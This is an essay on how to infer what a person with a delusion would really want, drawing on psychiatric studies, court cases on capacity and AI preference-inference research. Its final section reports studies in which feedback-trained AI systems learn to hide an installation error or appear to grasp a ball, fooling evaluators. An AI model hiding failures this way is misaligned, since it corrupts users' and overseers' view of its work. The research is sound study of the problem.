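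Some patients' views may have changed less than it appears. The American researchers suggest that patients who were privately unsure about refusing may have hidden their doubts while others were pressing them to go into hospital. In Norway, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital.

A patient can also approve of past treatment because other people say it was needed. One person in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* was glad of a forced admission because they had "apparently" been too confused to stay at home, and added, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" Relying on others may be a sensible way to fill a gap in memory. But if the recovered Daniel did the same, he would be repeating his doctors' judgment and adding little to it.

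Approval also varies with where patients are and how hospitals treat them. After three months, 86% of the involuntary patients interviewed in Naples thought their admission had been right, compared with 54% in east London. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and background didn't explain the gap. Across the ten European countries, 58% of forcibly medicated patients approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the rest. A recovered patient's judgment therefore partly reflects what happened in the hospital, which is unrelated to what the person would have wanted under better conditions.

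Even patients who approve of their treatment are often not grateful for it. In KwaZulu-Natal, 62% called their stay necessary but only 37% were pleased about it. Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures*, asked 97 patients with psychotic disorders in Berlin why staff had restrained, secluded or forcibly medicated them. On a scale from 1 to 4, patients rated their own acute need for treatment as a reason at 2.45 on average, and staff incompetence at 2.44. Those who blamed the staff more also remembered the experience as more distressing. Daniel, once recovered, might likewise think he had needed treatment but had not needed to be tied to a bed. An idealizer who asked him only whether the doctors had been right would miss this.

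Other patients do not endorse their admission. For *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine people with schizophrenia in Denmark as they were leaving hospital. None thought the admission had been entirely necessary. They said they had been angry or stressed, or completely well, and that support in the community could have kept them out of hospital. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users’ and carers’ experiences of assessment* includes a patient who came out more depressed and stressed than before.

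Some patients who still object to their admission may not have recovered. But if doctors treat every objection as a symptom, no patient's objection can count as evidence against the "thank you" theory. Some of these patients may also be right to object, because doctors sometimes admit people who don't need it.

Another difficulty is that the treatment helps to produce the person who approves of it. Someone whose family pressured him into a cult might also be glad of it later. Daniel's case differs because other people can test his water. When the recovered Daniel says he would have been wrong to sell his house, he is relying on a fact that would be true whether or not anyone had treated him. If he also says that his campaign would have been a waste of a life even if the plot had been real, he is making a new value judgment that no laboratory can check, and the earlier Daniel might have disagreed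 without being mistaken.

According to *Patients' Revisions*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer thinks that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve of treatment they had refused, this shows that doctors may have been right not to give the refusal too much weight. He doesn't think the later approval cancels the refusal. This view seems right, and it implies that approval is evidence of what patients in general would want on reflection, but doesn't guarantee that any one patient would want the same.

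### Deciding in advance

People whose illness comes and goes can write a self-binding directive while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Some countries give these directives legal force, including the Netherlands since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Directives avoid one weakness of approval given after treatment, which is that the person is judging something doctors have already done. The person may also know from experience what it is like to be well and to be ill.

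Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey by the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Most of these 565 had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been detained.

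Among the 463 supporters in this smaller group, 89% wrote that illness distorted their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as safety. One described being convinced during each episode that thoughts of suicide were "my true desires", and being extraordinarily grateful afterwards not to have acted on them. People who write that illness distorts their thinking are predicting that they will be glad of treatment, and also giving a reason why their judgment when well should count for more.

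Many of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as that a directive might be out of date by the time it was used. But 40% argued that their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and one insisted that being "mad" didn't take away the right to make bad decisions. Another wanted no treatment for mania, which made them happy and productive, and said that depression did far more damage. Someone with that view might sign a directive only for depression, so even a person who is well and knows the illness may want to keep part of it.

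The survey probably overstates support. The charity emailed about 20,000 people, and fewer than 6% completed a questionnaire. The question's opening words, that "some people think" a self-binding statement is a good idea, may also have encouraged agreement. And people on a charity's mailing list are likely to accept their diagnosis already.

Such requests also raise a problem of principle, because the devout man who asks people to ignore him if he ever loses his faith is making one, and Daniel could too. But the patients have been through several episodes and can point to what went wrong with their thinking, such as plans they later regretted. Daniel has no earlier recovery to learn from, so his directive would rest on the belief in question.

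### Values that change with the illness

Some people remain attached to what they experienced even after they recover. Mike Jackson and Bill Fulford describe several in *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (1997). One, Simon, was a successful American professional who faced a damaging lawsuit from his colleagues. While he prayed, candle wax dripped onto his Bible, and he took the marks as a personal message from God. Many psychiatrists would call this a delusional perception, in which someone finds a special meaning in an ordinary event. But Simon drew confidence from the experience, won his case, went on with his career and continued to value what had happened.

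Simon went on functioning well, so he had no illness to recover from in the usual sense. His case still matters here because he kept his belief, which would therefore pass a test based on a person's settled opinion in good health. Ayob uses people like him to argue about autonomy. For clinicians, they show the risk of assuming that everyone would reject a belief like his once they were thinking clearly.

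Anorexia raises a different problem, since it can change what someone values without any obvious factual mistake. In *Competence to Refuse Treatment in Anorexia Nervosa* (2003), Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with the illness. Most did well on the MacArthur test and understood that they could die. But some said that being thin had mattered more to them than staying alive, and some felt that anorexia was part of who they were. If we corrected all their false beliefs, those who thought this way might still refuse to eat. They were close to Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic, who is an imaginary and more extreme case.

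According to *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, many young people are later grateful for compulsory treatment, particularly if they had good relationships with their carers and the staff. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that participants mostly disliked hospital treatment, whether or not it was compulsory, though many came to accept that it had been necessary, especially for improving their nutrition.

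With Ron's pneumonia or Daniel's water, the later opinion is better because it rests on a true belief. A recovered anorexia patient may know no more about food or death than she did before, and simply care more about living, so we need another reason to say that her later values are the right ones. One possible reason is that they match the values she had before she fell ill, so that the illness looks like an interruption. This works well for someone who was ill for a year at twenty-five, but less well for someone who became ill at twelve and has never had adult values apart from anorexia. There may be no definite answer to what she would want without the illness until she has recovered and formed new values. The same could be true of Daniel if he had started his campaign as a young man, before settling on any other life's work.

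### What a delusion may protect

Recovery can also be painful. Someone who stops believing they are a famous broadcaster has to accept that they never were one. The Maudsley results contain a small sign of this. Across the whole sample, patients with capacity were more depressed than those without it. Among patients with psychotic disorders, the difference was small and could have been due to chance, but Owen and colleagues suggest that depressed mood in these patients may indicate some insight.

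Larger studies have found similar results. Belvederi Murri and colleagues (2015) combined studies of people with schizophrenia and similar conditions and found that those with better insight tended to be slightly more depressed. This doesn't show that insight causes depression, since depression may also make people readier to agree that something is wrong with them. Bourgeois and colleagues (2004), in *Awareness of Disorder and Suicide Risk in the Treatment of Schizophrenia*, followed patients who were already at high risk of suicide. Those who were more aware of their illness at the start were at greater risk, apparently because they were more depressed and hopeless. But patients whose awareness improved during treatment were at lower risk. It may therefore matter a great deal whether people get help when they learn that they are ill.

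Some delusions may protect people from painful facts. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* (Bortolotti, 2014) discusses BX, a talented musician. A car accident left him quadriplegic and unable to speak without an electronic device, and his partner ended their relationship soon afterwards. At first he seemed to understand his situation and was deeply distressed. About a year after the accident, he became convinced that he and his partner had recently married, and nothing could persuade him otherwise. The delusion faded over some months. By the time he finished physical rehabilitation and was ready to go home, he accepted that she had moved on.

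The clinician who reported the case thought that the delusion had held off depression when BX was least able to cope with it. Bortolotti argues that such delusions can help people's knowledge as well as their mood. She calls a delusion "epistemically innocent" if adopting it brings a significant benefit to the person's knowledge that they could not have got otherwise. She accepts that delusions can also do harm. People with delusional beliefs about a romance may lose interest in their families and friends, and people who deny that they are paralysed may see no point in rehabilitation.

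We can't tell from BX's case whether he would have become severely depressed without the delusion. His recovery from the delusion may also have had a physical cause that happened to coincide with his rehabilitation. But the case suggests that correcting a belief as soon as possible may not be best. An ideal advisor can take this into account, unlike belief substitution.

Persecutory delusions may protect people too, although they are frightening. Bortolotti describes suggestions that a delusion can end a period of anxious uncertainty by explaining strange experiences, and that blaming enemies can protect self-esteem. If Daniel's friends had drifted away, for example, it might hurt less to believe that the neighbours had turned them against him than that they had lost interest. Once he recovered, he would have to face the loss of those friends, as well as the years and money he had spent on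 the supposed plot. He might agree that he had needed treatment and still feel worse than before.

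## How courts and substitute decision-makers treat values built on delusions

Daniel's later approval can't guide his doctors, because they have to act before they know whether he will give it. In most legal systems they first ask whether he has decision-making capacity. If he does, he can usually refuse treatment for a physical illness, however foolish his reasons, and nobody idealizes his preferences. If he doesn't, someone else must decide for him, and lawyers have developed their own versions of idealization for doing so.

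### Substituted judgment and best interests

Substituted judgment means choosing for someone what they would have chosen if they had been able to decide. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the English Lord Chancellor used it to give a mentally ill man's relatives money from his estate, reasoning that he would probably have given it to them himself.

American courts later extended the idea to medicine. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. The court asked what he would decide if he were competent, but it counted his present and future incompetence among the facts he would have to consider. Most competent patients would have accepted chemotherapy, but Saikewicz would have suffered through it without understanding why,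 and the court agreed that doctors should withhold it.

This works like the advice model, which also takes the actual person's condition into account. But Saikewicz had never been competent, and there may have been no fact about what he would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrongly even about what ordinary patients would choose, which is one reason researchers have proposed software to predict those choices.

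The other standard, best interests, traditionally meant whatever would be good for the person. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 combines it with something like substituted judgment. Under section 4(6), the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would likely influence their decision if they had capacity, and any other factors the person would likely consider if they could. None of these is decisive. Baroness Hale said, in a passage the Court of Protection quoted in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the patient's place but also look at the patient's welfare "in the widest sense".

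Under section 4(6), a judge has to consider Daniel's wish to leave his house because it is a present wish, even though it comes from the delusion. It is less clear whether the delusion belongs among the beliefs that would influence him if he had capacity. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Daniel could gain capacity by losing the delusion. He could also gain it by becoming able to weigh the evidence against the delusion, and he might still believe in the plot after doing so. The Act doesn't specify which of these possibilities the judge should assume.

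Ontario's Health Care Consent Act is more definite. A relative deciding in a patient's best interests must consider the values the patient held while capable and would still act on if capable. This excludes values Daniel acquired when he was too ill to make treatment decisions. But someone can have a delusion and still be capable of deciding about treatment, so a relative following this rule might still have to consider a value that depends on the plot.

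### C and his gangrenous foot

The leading English case on delusions and capacity is *Re C*, which Mr Justice Thorpe decided in October 1993. C was 68, had chronic paranoid schizophrenia, and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He believed he had his own international medical practice, according to *Re C*, a summary for students from Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

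C then developed gangrene in his foot. *The Right to Choose* (1994) recounts that a surgeon gave him at best a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital wouldn't promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court to forbid it.

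According to The Independent's *Law Report*, Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. Belief was the difficult stage for C, because he didn't seem to accept that he might soon die. An outside psychiatrist couldn't tell whether this came from his illness, from ordinary conviction, or from both. C had persecutory delusions, but there was no evidence that he blamed his doctors for the state of his foot. The surgeon had met many patients who refused to lose a limb, and he said the amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death. C's own psychiatrist was sure he lacked capacity, but nobody had told her that the danger had fallen after the smaller operation.

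Thorpe concluded that C believed the information "in his own way" and granted the injunction. According to 4PB's *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*, the order also bound any other hospital C might move to, unless he consented in writing.

Thorpe asked whether the illness had left C unable to make this particular decision, not what C would want if he stopped believing he had a medical practice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, so C didn't have to prove that his refusal was free of delusion. This seems reasonable for his wish to keep both feet, which many people without delusions would share, but less so for his doubts about dying, which could have been a symptom. Thorpe might have required greater capacity if death had still been close, because the Court of Appeal had already held in *Re T* that a patient needs more capacity for a graver refusal.

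A delusion matters much more when it is about the treatment. *Doncaster & Bassetlaw Hospitals NHS Trust & Anor v C* concerned a woman with schizophrenia and a diseased kidney. She thought her scans belonged to someone else and that medical treatment was part of a plot against her. Her psychiatrist concluded that she lacked the capacity to make decisions about her physical health. Daniel would be in her position if he refused an operation because he thought his neighbours had bribed the surgeon, but he would be in the position of the patient in *Re C* if he refused because he couldn't bear to lose a foot.

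Parliament left Thorpe's belief stage out of the 2005 Act, but judges still have to decide how disbelief affects capacity. In 2023 a judge found that Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disease, lacked capacity because she didn't believe her doctors when they told her she was dying. Two psychiatrists had thought she had capacity. The Court of Appeal overturned the finding in 2024, after her death. It held that disbelieving doctors does not automatically mean a person lacks capacity, though someone who can't accept well-established medical facts may be unable to understand or weigh them.

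### Starson and his physics

C's delusion seemed to have little to do with his foot, but the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003) concerned a man whose delusions were much closer to what he valued. Scott Starson had no formal training in physics but had published papers in the field, including one with a Stanford professor. He also claimed at various times to be the world's greatest scientist, to communicate with extraterrestrials and to be leading efforts to build a starship. He was in an Ontario psychiatric hospital because a court had found him not criminally responsible for making death threats.

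Starson's psychiatrists proposed antipsychotic drugs and mood stabilisers for bipolar disorder. He refused because earlier drugs had slowed his thinking so much that he couldn't do physics. He said the normality the proposed drugs were meant to bring "would be worse than death for me".

Ontario's test requires that a patient be able to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of accepting or refusing treatment. The province's Consent and Capacity Board found Starson incapable, but the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three.

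The majority held that a patient needn't call his condition an illness, as long as he can recognise that it affects him. Starson admitted to having manic symptoms and wanted to stay in hospital for therapy. He knew the drugs were supposed to slow his brain down, and his psychiatrist agreed, up to a point, that this was the aim. The Board had also found that he didn't appreciate that he might get worse without treatment, but nobody at the hearing had asked him about it. The majority added that a patient who fails to appreciate something isn't necessarily *unable* to, since the doctors may not have explained it.

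Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, relied on three clinical signs of appreciation, one of which is that the patient's choice isn't substantially based on a delusional belief. She thought the Board had ample evidence that Starson's delusions prevented him from applying the information to himself. One of his psychiatrists had testified that Starson's intelligence might even be "reinforcing his delusional system", much as Jaspers had observed of other patients.

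Starson refused medication because he deeply valued his work in physics and believed the drugs would end it. Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues report in *Treatment Delayed* that, according to his mother, he had written scientific papers only while on medication. If she was right, a better-informed Starson might have asked for the drugs for the sake of his physics. But the judges had to decide only whether he was capable of choosing, and the majority thought the Board had erred by asking what was best for him.

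Solomon and colleagues also report that Starson then stayed in hospital without medication and got worse. He came to believe that if he ate or drank too much, his son would be tortured, though he had no son. By February 2005 he was emaciated and close to kidney failure. His psychiatrist found him incapable, the Board agreed, and his mother consented to injections of antipsychotic medication. By August his health had improved dramatically, and in 2007 he got permission to live in the community, though he had to return to hospital twice. His medication ended in May 2008, when he sought a new hearing about his capacity, and by September he was back in secure custody.

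Solomon and colleagues want Ontario to change its law, and Starson's history is strong evidence of the harm that can follow from respecting a refusal. It doesn't settle whether he was capable when he refused in 1998, because a capable person can make a choice that turns out terribly. Starson did say he would rather risk a great deal than be normal, but he later starved himself to protect an imaginary child, and he can hardly have had that in mind.

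### Mr B and his angels

Mr B was 73 and had been mentally ill since his mid-twenties. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and said they had stopped him from stealing. He also had diabetes and a badly infected foot, and a surgeon expected him to die within a week or two without an amputation. Mr B refused, so the hospital asked the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack capacity, to authorise the operation.

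All parties agreed that he lacked capacity. He thought his leg would get better if he was allowed to use it, and he refused to discuss the options. He had also told one visitor that the Lord didn't want him to lose the leg. The hospital argued that his religious wishes should carry very little weight because they were so closely connected with the cause of his incapacity.

Mr Justice Peter Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked with him for over an hour before rejecting this argument. He held that once someone lacks capacity, there is "no theoretical limit" to how much or how little their wishes can count. Delusions may justify giving a wish less weight, but they don't do so automatically. Mr B had held his beliefs for so long that Jackson thought it no more meaningful to imagine him without them than to speak of "an unmusical Mozart". He described the beliefs as Mr B's faith rather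 than as delusions.

In effect, Jackson treated the idealized preference as undefined. Nobody could say what Mr B would want if he had been well for the past fifty years, so Jackson based his decision on the man he had met. But he treated Mr B's belief that his foot would heal as a mistake and relied on the surgeon's prognosis. He also treated the voices both as evidence that Mr B lacked capacity and as part of an outlook that deserved respect.

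There were many other reasons against the operation. Staff would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and keep him sedated for some time afterwards. He would never have lived in his own home again, and he didn't want to go into a nursing home, because his partner had died in one. One doctor guessed, very roughly, that he might live for three years. An expert psychiatrist who had favoured surgery "by a very fine margin" told the court that he didn't really know. Jackson said that there was a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them, and refused to authorise the amputation.

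So much else weighed against surgery that it is hard to tell how much Mr B's faith contributed to the result. Series (2016) observes in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* that Jackson placed significant weight on Mr B's wishes. Other patients have had less success. Wheeler (2016) writes in *Sentiments* that judges generally accept that saving a life justifies amputation when the patient lacks capacity. In *Surrey and Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust v Ms AB*, also from 2015, a severely depressed woman had delusions about the hospital staff and her own power to treat her wound. The judge authorised an amputation above the knee, though everyone expected it to harm her mental health.

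AB's delusions led her to believe false things about her treatment, and Mr B falsely believed that his foot would heal. But Mr B also had a faith that had shaped his life for decades, and he said that he didn't want the operation even if he was going to die. He could therefore still refuse after accepting that his foot wouldn't heal, whereas a patient who refuses only because she thinks she can cure herself would have no reason to refuse once she accepted that she couldn't.

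### Will and preferences

Some human rights lawyers think judges should follow wishes built on delusions rather than weigh them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states must abolish substitute decision-making and stop using mental capacity tests to take away people's right to decide. The committee said that if nobody can find out what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

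This standard would help with an unconscious patient who has left some record of what mattered to her. It is harder to apply to Daniel, who says clearly that he wants to move and doesn't want medication. If clear wishes need no interpretation, other people must respect them even when they rest on a delusion. Critics, including the psychiatrist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues in a 2015 article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, have argued that the committee's position could damage patients' health and endanger their lives. Its defenders answer that people with disabilities should be as free as anyone else to make bad decisions, and that with enough support many would make better ones.

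In *World Psychiatry* in 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguished a person's "will" from their "preferences". A person's will consists of their deeply held and fairly stable values, commitments and beliefs, while their preferences are what they want at the moment. When the two diverge seriously, Szmukler thinks the will should usually take priority. If a woman who has always loved her family becomes psychotic and wants to cut them off, her will is still to stay in contact with them. This view explains why someone with bipolar disorder might reasonably sign a self-binding directive, and it applies in principle to anyone whose judgment fails, whatever the cause.

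Supporters of the committee can object that somebody still has to decide when a person's present wishes depart too far from their will. That judgment would work much like a test of capacity, and doctors would probably make it.

Mr B's case is also a problem for defining will as a person's stable and deeply held commitments, because his included obeying the angels. Daniel's case is less clear. He was attached to his house before he feared the water, but he has now spent years on his campaign. If the campaign becomes part of his will once it has lasted long enough, his delusion gains authority by going untreated. Szmukler could reply that a person's will must also fit the rest of their values, but Daniel's campaign fits his other values quite well as long as he believes in the plot.

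In Mr B's case, Jackson considered a milder reform proposed by the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law in England and Wales. The reform would treat an incapacitated person's wishes as decisive unless there was good reason not to. Jackson thought lawyers would then simply argue about what counted as a good reason.

### Choices made in advance

Another way to avoid acting on a delusion is to follow the wishes the person expressed before it affected the decision. In Ontario, a substitute decision-maker must follow any applicable wish that the patient expressed while capable and at least 16 years old. The substitute may consider the patient's best interests only if there is no such wish.

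Honoring a patient's earlier refusal of treatment can have harsh results. Solomon and colleagues describe Edwin Sevels, who had a psychotic illness and had spent 404 days in seclusion by the time a court considered his case in 1994. The hospital couldn't treat him because a relative reported that he had once refused treatment while apparently competent. His psychiatrists argued that he hadn't been competent since 1965, so his illness might have caused that refusal too. The judge reluctantly upheld the refusal. When Sevels finally received medication in 1997, he improved rapidly.

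A patient's earlier wishes may also not apply to new circumstances. Paul Conway, another Ontario patient, had persistent delusions that male staff were trying to rape him, and had refused antipsychotic drugs for years. By 1997 his condition was worse and newer drugs were available. A lower court concluded that he would still have refused them if he had been competent. In 2002 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that this was the wrong question, and rejected substituted judgment for patients with no usable record of their wishes. If Conway's earlier refusal didn't apply to the new situation, his mother had to act in his best interests, whatever he would have chosen.

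In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make a binding advance decision to refuse treatment for a physical illness, but can't use one to demand treatment. But under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can give detained patients medication for a mental disorder without their consent, even if they have capacity. If Daniel's doctors detained him and wanted to treat the delusion itself, they might not need to ask what he would have chosen without it. It isn't always obvious which treatments this power covers. One issue in *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v MC* (2025) was whether it covered treatment for a man's physical health.

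The Mental Health Act 2025 amends the 1983 Act but keeps compulsory treatment. It requires clinicians to consider a patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when choosing a treatment, and to involve the patient in the decision. Health services must also tell people about advance choice documents and help them write one. People use these documents to say, while they are well, how they would like doctors to treat them if they become ill. Clinicians must take the document into account but don't have to follow it. If it contains a valid refusal of a particular drug, they need a compelling reason to give that drug anyway, and a second doctor has to agree. The same protection applies when a patient with capacity refuses the drug at the time of treatment. The government plans to introduce the changes in stages over about ten years.

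A refusal based on a delusion gets less protection when the person lacks capacity, though clinicians must still consider the wishes and values behind it. If Daniel wrote an advance choice document now, he might well have the capacity to do so, since he can understand what a drug does and explain why he doesn't want it. Doctors would then need a compelling reason to override his refusal, even if he made it because he believes in the plot.

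### When judges remove the delusion

Judges tend to set a delusion aside when it gives the patient false information about the decision and the patient can't weigh the evidence against it. They tend to leave it in place if the patient has capacity despite it, or if it has shaped the patient's values for so long that judges can't say who the patient would be without it. But a different judge might well have ordered Mr B's operation.

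Suppose Daniel lacks the capacity to decide about his house and the Court of Protection has to decide whether to sell it. A judge would probably start from the laboratory results and conclude that Daniel would stay if he could weigh them. But his fear is one of his present feelings. If treatment had failed and he was miserable in the house, the judge could approve the sale without accepting that there was a plot, for the same reason an ideal advisor might want him to move.

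Daniel's campaign is closer to Mr B's faith. After thirty years, Daniel might be as hard for a judge to imagine without his campaign as Mr B without his angels. But unlike Mr B's belief in angels, Daniel's belief about his neighbours could be disproved by testing the water. A judge might therefore let him keep his files and write his letters, since these give his life a purpose, but refuse to let him spend his savings on private detectives.

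## How AI systems infer what a user really wants

An AI system usually has only Daniel's behaviour to go on, such as what he buys, searches for and types, whereas a judge who has to decide for him can visit him and question his doctors. To estimate what he would want if he knew his water was safe, the system has to separate what he values from what he believes, though both affect almost everything he does.

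### Working backwards from choices

Researchers call this task preference inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when it involves a sequence of actions. The system starts with a model of how people choose, observes their choices, and infers which values would make those choices likely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

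The usual model of choice is the softmax formula:

Pr(*a*) = exp(α × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(α × EU(*b*))

Pr(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses action *a*, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. EU is expected utility, calculated from the person's own probabilities, P, and utilities, *u*. The number α measures how reliably they choose the option they expect to be better. When α is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the action they expect to be best.

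Many systems assume that the person knows the relevant facts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to drop that assumption. In one of its examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting donut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

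Their program gave a probability to each combination of beliefs, utilities and biases. The person's route suggested a strong liking for noodles if they were fairly sure the noodle shop was open, but it was no evidence either way if they knew the shop was closed. The program therefore had to estimate beliefs and utilities together.

When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain routes like this one, their three most common kinds of explanation matched the program's top three. People mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation. The groups had only 31 and 40 people, and everyone was explaining a simple trip to lunch.

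### Two Daniels who buy the same water

Suppose that bottled water costs Daniel 5 units of utility, counting both money and bother. At least two descriptions of him fit his purchases.

| | First Daniel | Second Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability he gives to poison | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Harm he attaches to drinking it | 100 | 95,000 |
| Expected loss from tap water, as he sees it | 95 | 95 |
| What he buys now | Bottled water | Bottled water |
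| Expected loss at the true probability, 0.001 | 0.1 | 95 |
| What he would choose at the true probability | Tap water | Bottled water |

The first Daniel has a delusion and fairly ordinary values, while the second has accurate beliefs and an extreme aversion to poison. If α is 0.05, the softmax formula gives each of them about a 99% chance of buying bottled water each day, so the system can't tell them apart, no matter how many purchases it records. Changing the price wouldn't help, because both would stop buying once bottled water cost more than 95.

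A shop that only wants to predict sales doesn't need to know which Daniel is its customer. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions hold even when a person's choices aren't enough to identify their beliefs and values. But the difference matters for belief substitution, which corrects the first Daniel's preference for bottled water and leaves the second's unchanged.

Economists commonly solve this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. For Daniel, that would mean choosing the second description. The system would record his fear of the plot as a horror of poison, and replacing his beliefs would change nothing, because the system would already treat them as correct. It would also conclude that an informed Daniel should sell his house, since it would put his loss at 95 if he stayed and 30 if he moved. This inference from the arithmetic suggests that a standard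 assumption could lead a system to record a delusion as a value.

The opposite approach is to assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who estimated what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming the players wanted to win each game. If a system assumed that Daniel minds being poisoned about as much as other people do, it could infer that he is nearly certain of the plot. Harsanyi relied on a similar idea when he appealed to the desires people share. This approach works less well for Daniel's campaign, because people differ widely in how much they would sacrifice to expose a crime.

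The system could also look for a situation where the two Daniels would behave differently. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their values, up to a constant. Suppose Daniel visits a friend in another town, where the risk of poison is also 0.001. The first Daniel would drink from the tap, because his neighbours are far away, but the second would bring his own bottles. This wouldn't work if the first Daniel thought the plotters had followed him.

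A bet could also distinguish the two Daniels. Suppose Daniel can win 10 units if a laboratory finds poison in his water and lose 10 if it doesn't. The first Daniel expects to gain 9 units and accepts, whereas the second expects to lose almost 10 and refuses. But if the first Daniel thought the plotters controlled the laboratory, he would also refuse, and the system would mistake him for the second.

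His response to evidence might be more informative. With the likelihoods used earlier, two clean results from independent laboratories he trusts would reduce the expected loss from tap water to about 0.3 for the second Daniel, who has the extreme fear, so he would stop buying bottled water. The first Daniel, who has the delusion, would still have an expected loss of about 5, which would leave him undecided.

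### What behaviour cannot settle

All these tests assume that Daniel chooses what he expects to be best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without any such assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's values into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner.

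Daniel might want to be safe and choose sensibly given his beliefs. He might instead want to be poisoned and always pick the worst option by his own standards. He might value buying bottles for its own sake, or value nothing and buy them automatically. Each account predicts every purchase he makes, so watching him shop in another town wouldn't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their values, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the person's values and their planner (the process that turns values into actions) leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, because they leave out the many particular biases that real people have. A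 realistic explanation is probably more complicated, though they argue for this without proving it.

*Occam's razor* applies to systems that start with almost no assumptions, but developers don't have to build systems that way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs some "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, nobody who sees Daniel carrying bottles home thinks he wants to be poisoned.

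For someone with a delusion, these assumptions also determine what counts as a mistake. If a system's designers treated every unusual fear as an error, it would correct Daniel's preference, but it might also "correct" a harmless love of trees that talk. Armstrong and Mindermann note that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, within a culture, and even in the same person over time. An account of Daniel's irrationality would therefore partly reflect the judgments of whoever wrote it. Psychiatrists face a similar difficulty when deciding which beliefs are ordinary in a patient's culture.

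*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem for AI systems. An observer can only partly infer an agent's beliefs about the world from its behaviour, which limits how well anyone can predict what it will do when circumstances change. Replacing Daniel's delusional beliefs is such a change, since nobody has seen how he behaves without them.

### Feedback from people with false beliefs

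Companies also train AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the person giving feedback can't see everything the system did. The paper's model uses the softmax formula, but the person compares what they *believe* happened. If the training method ignores this, the system learns to do whatever looks good to that person. In one example, an assistant installing software learns to hide the error message when an installation fails. A user who sees no message may assume the assistant never attempted the installation, which looks better than a failure.

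Suppose Daniel has an assistant that controls his water filter. It can leave the filter alone or run a noisy cleaning cycle, which is useless because the water is already safe. Daniel thinks the cycle removes poison and rates it highly, so the assistant learns to run it day and night. Lang and colleagues studied mistakes about an AI's actions, not delusions about neighbours, so applying their work to Daniel is an inference. But their mathematics allows the person to have any belief, however unreasonable.

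A better method would treat feedback as a response to what the person thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that evaluators thought was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. If we know what the evaluators believed, we can conclude that they like grasping and train the robot to do that. Similarly, if we know that Daniel was praising the removal of poison, we can conclude that he wants to be healthy, and so leave the filter off, which is belief substitution carried out by a machine.

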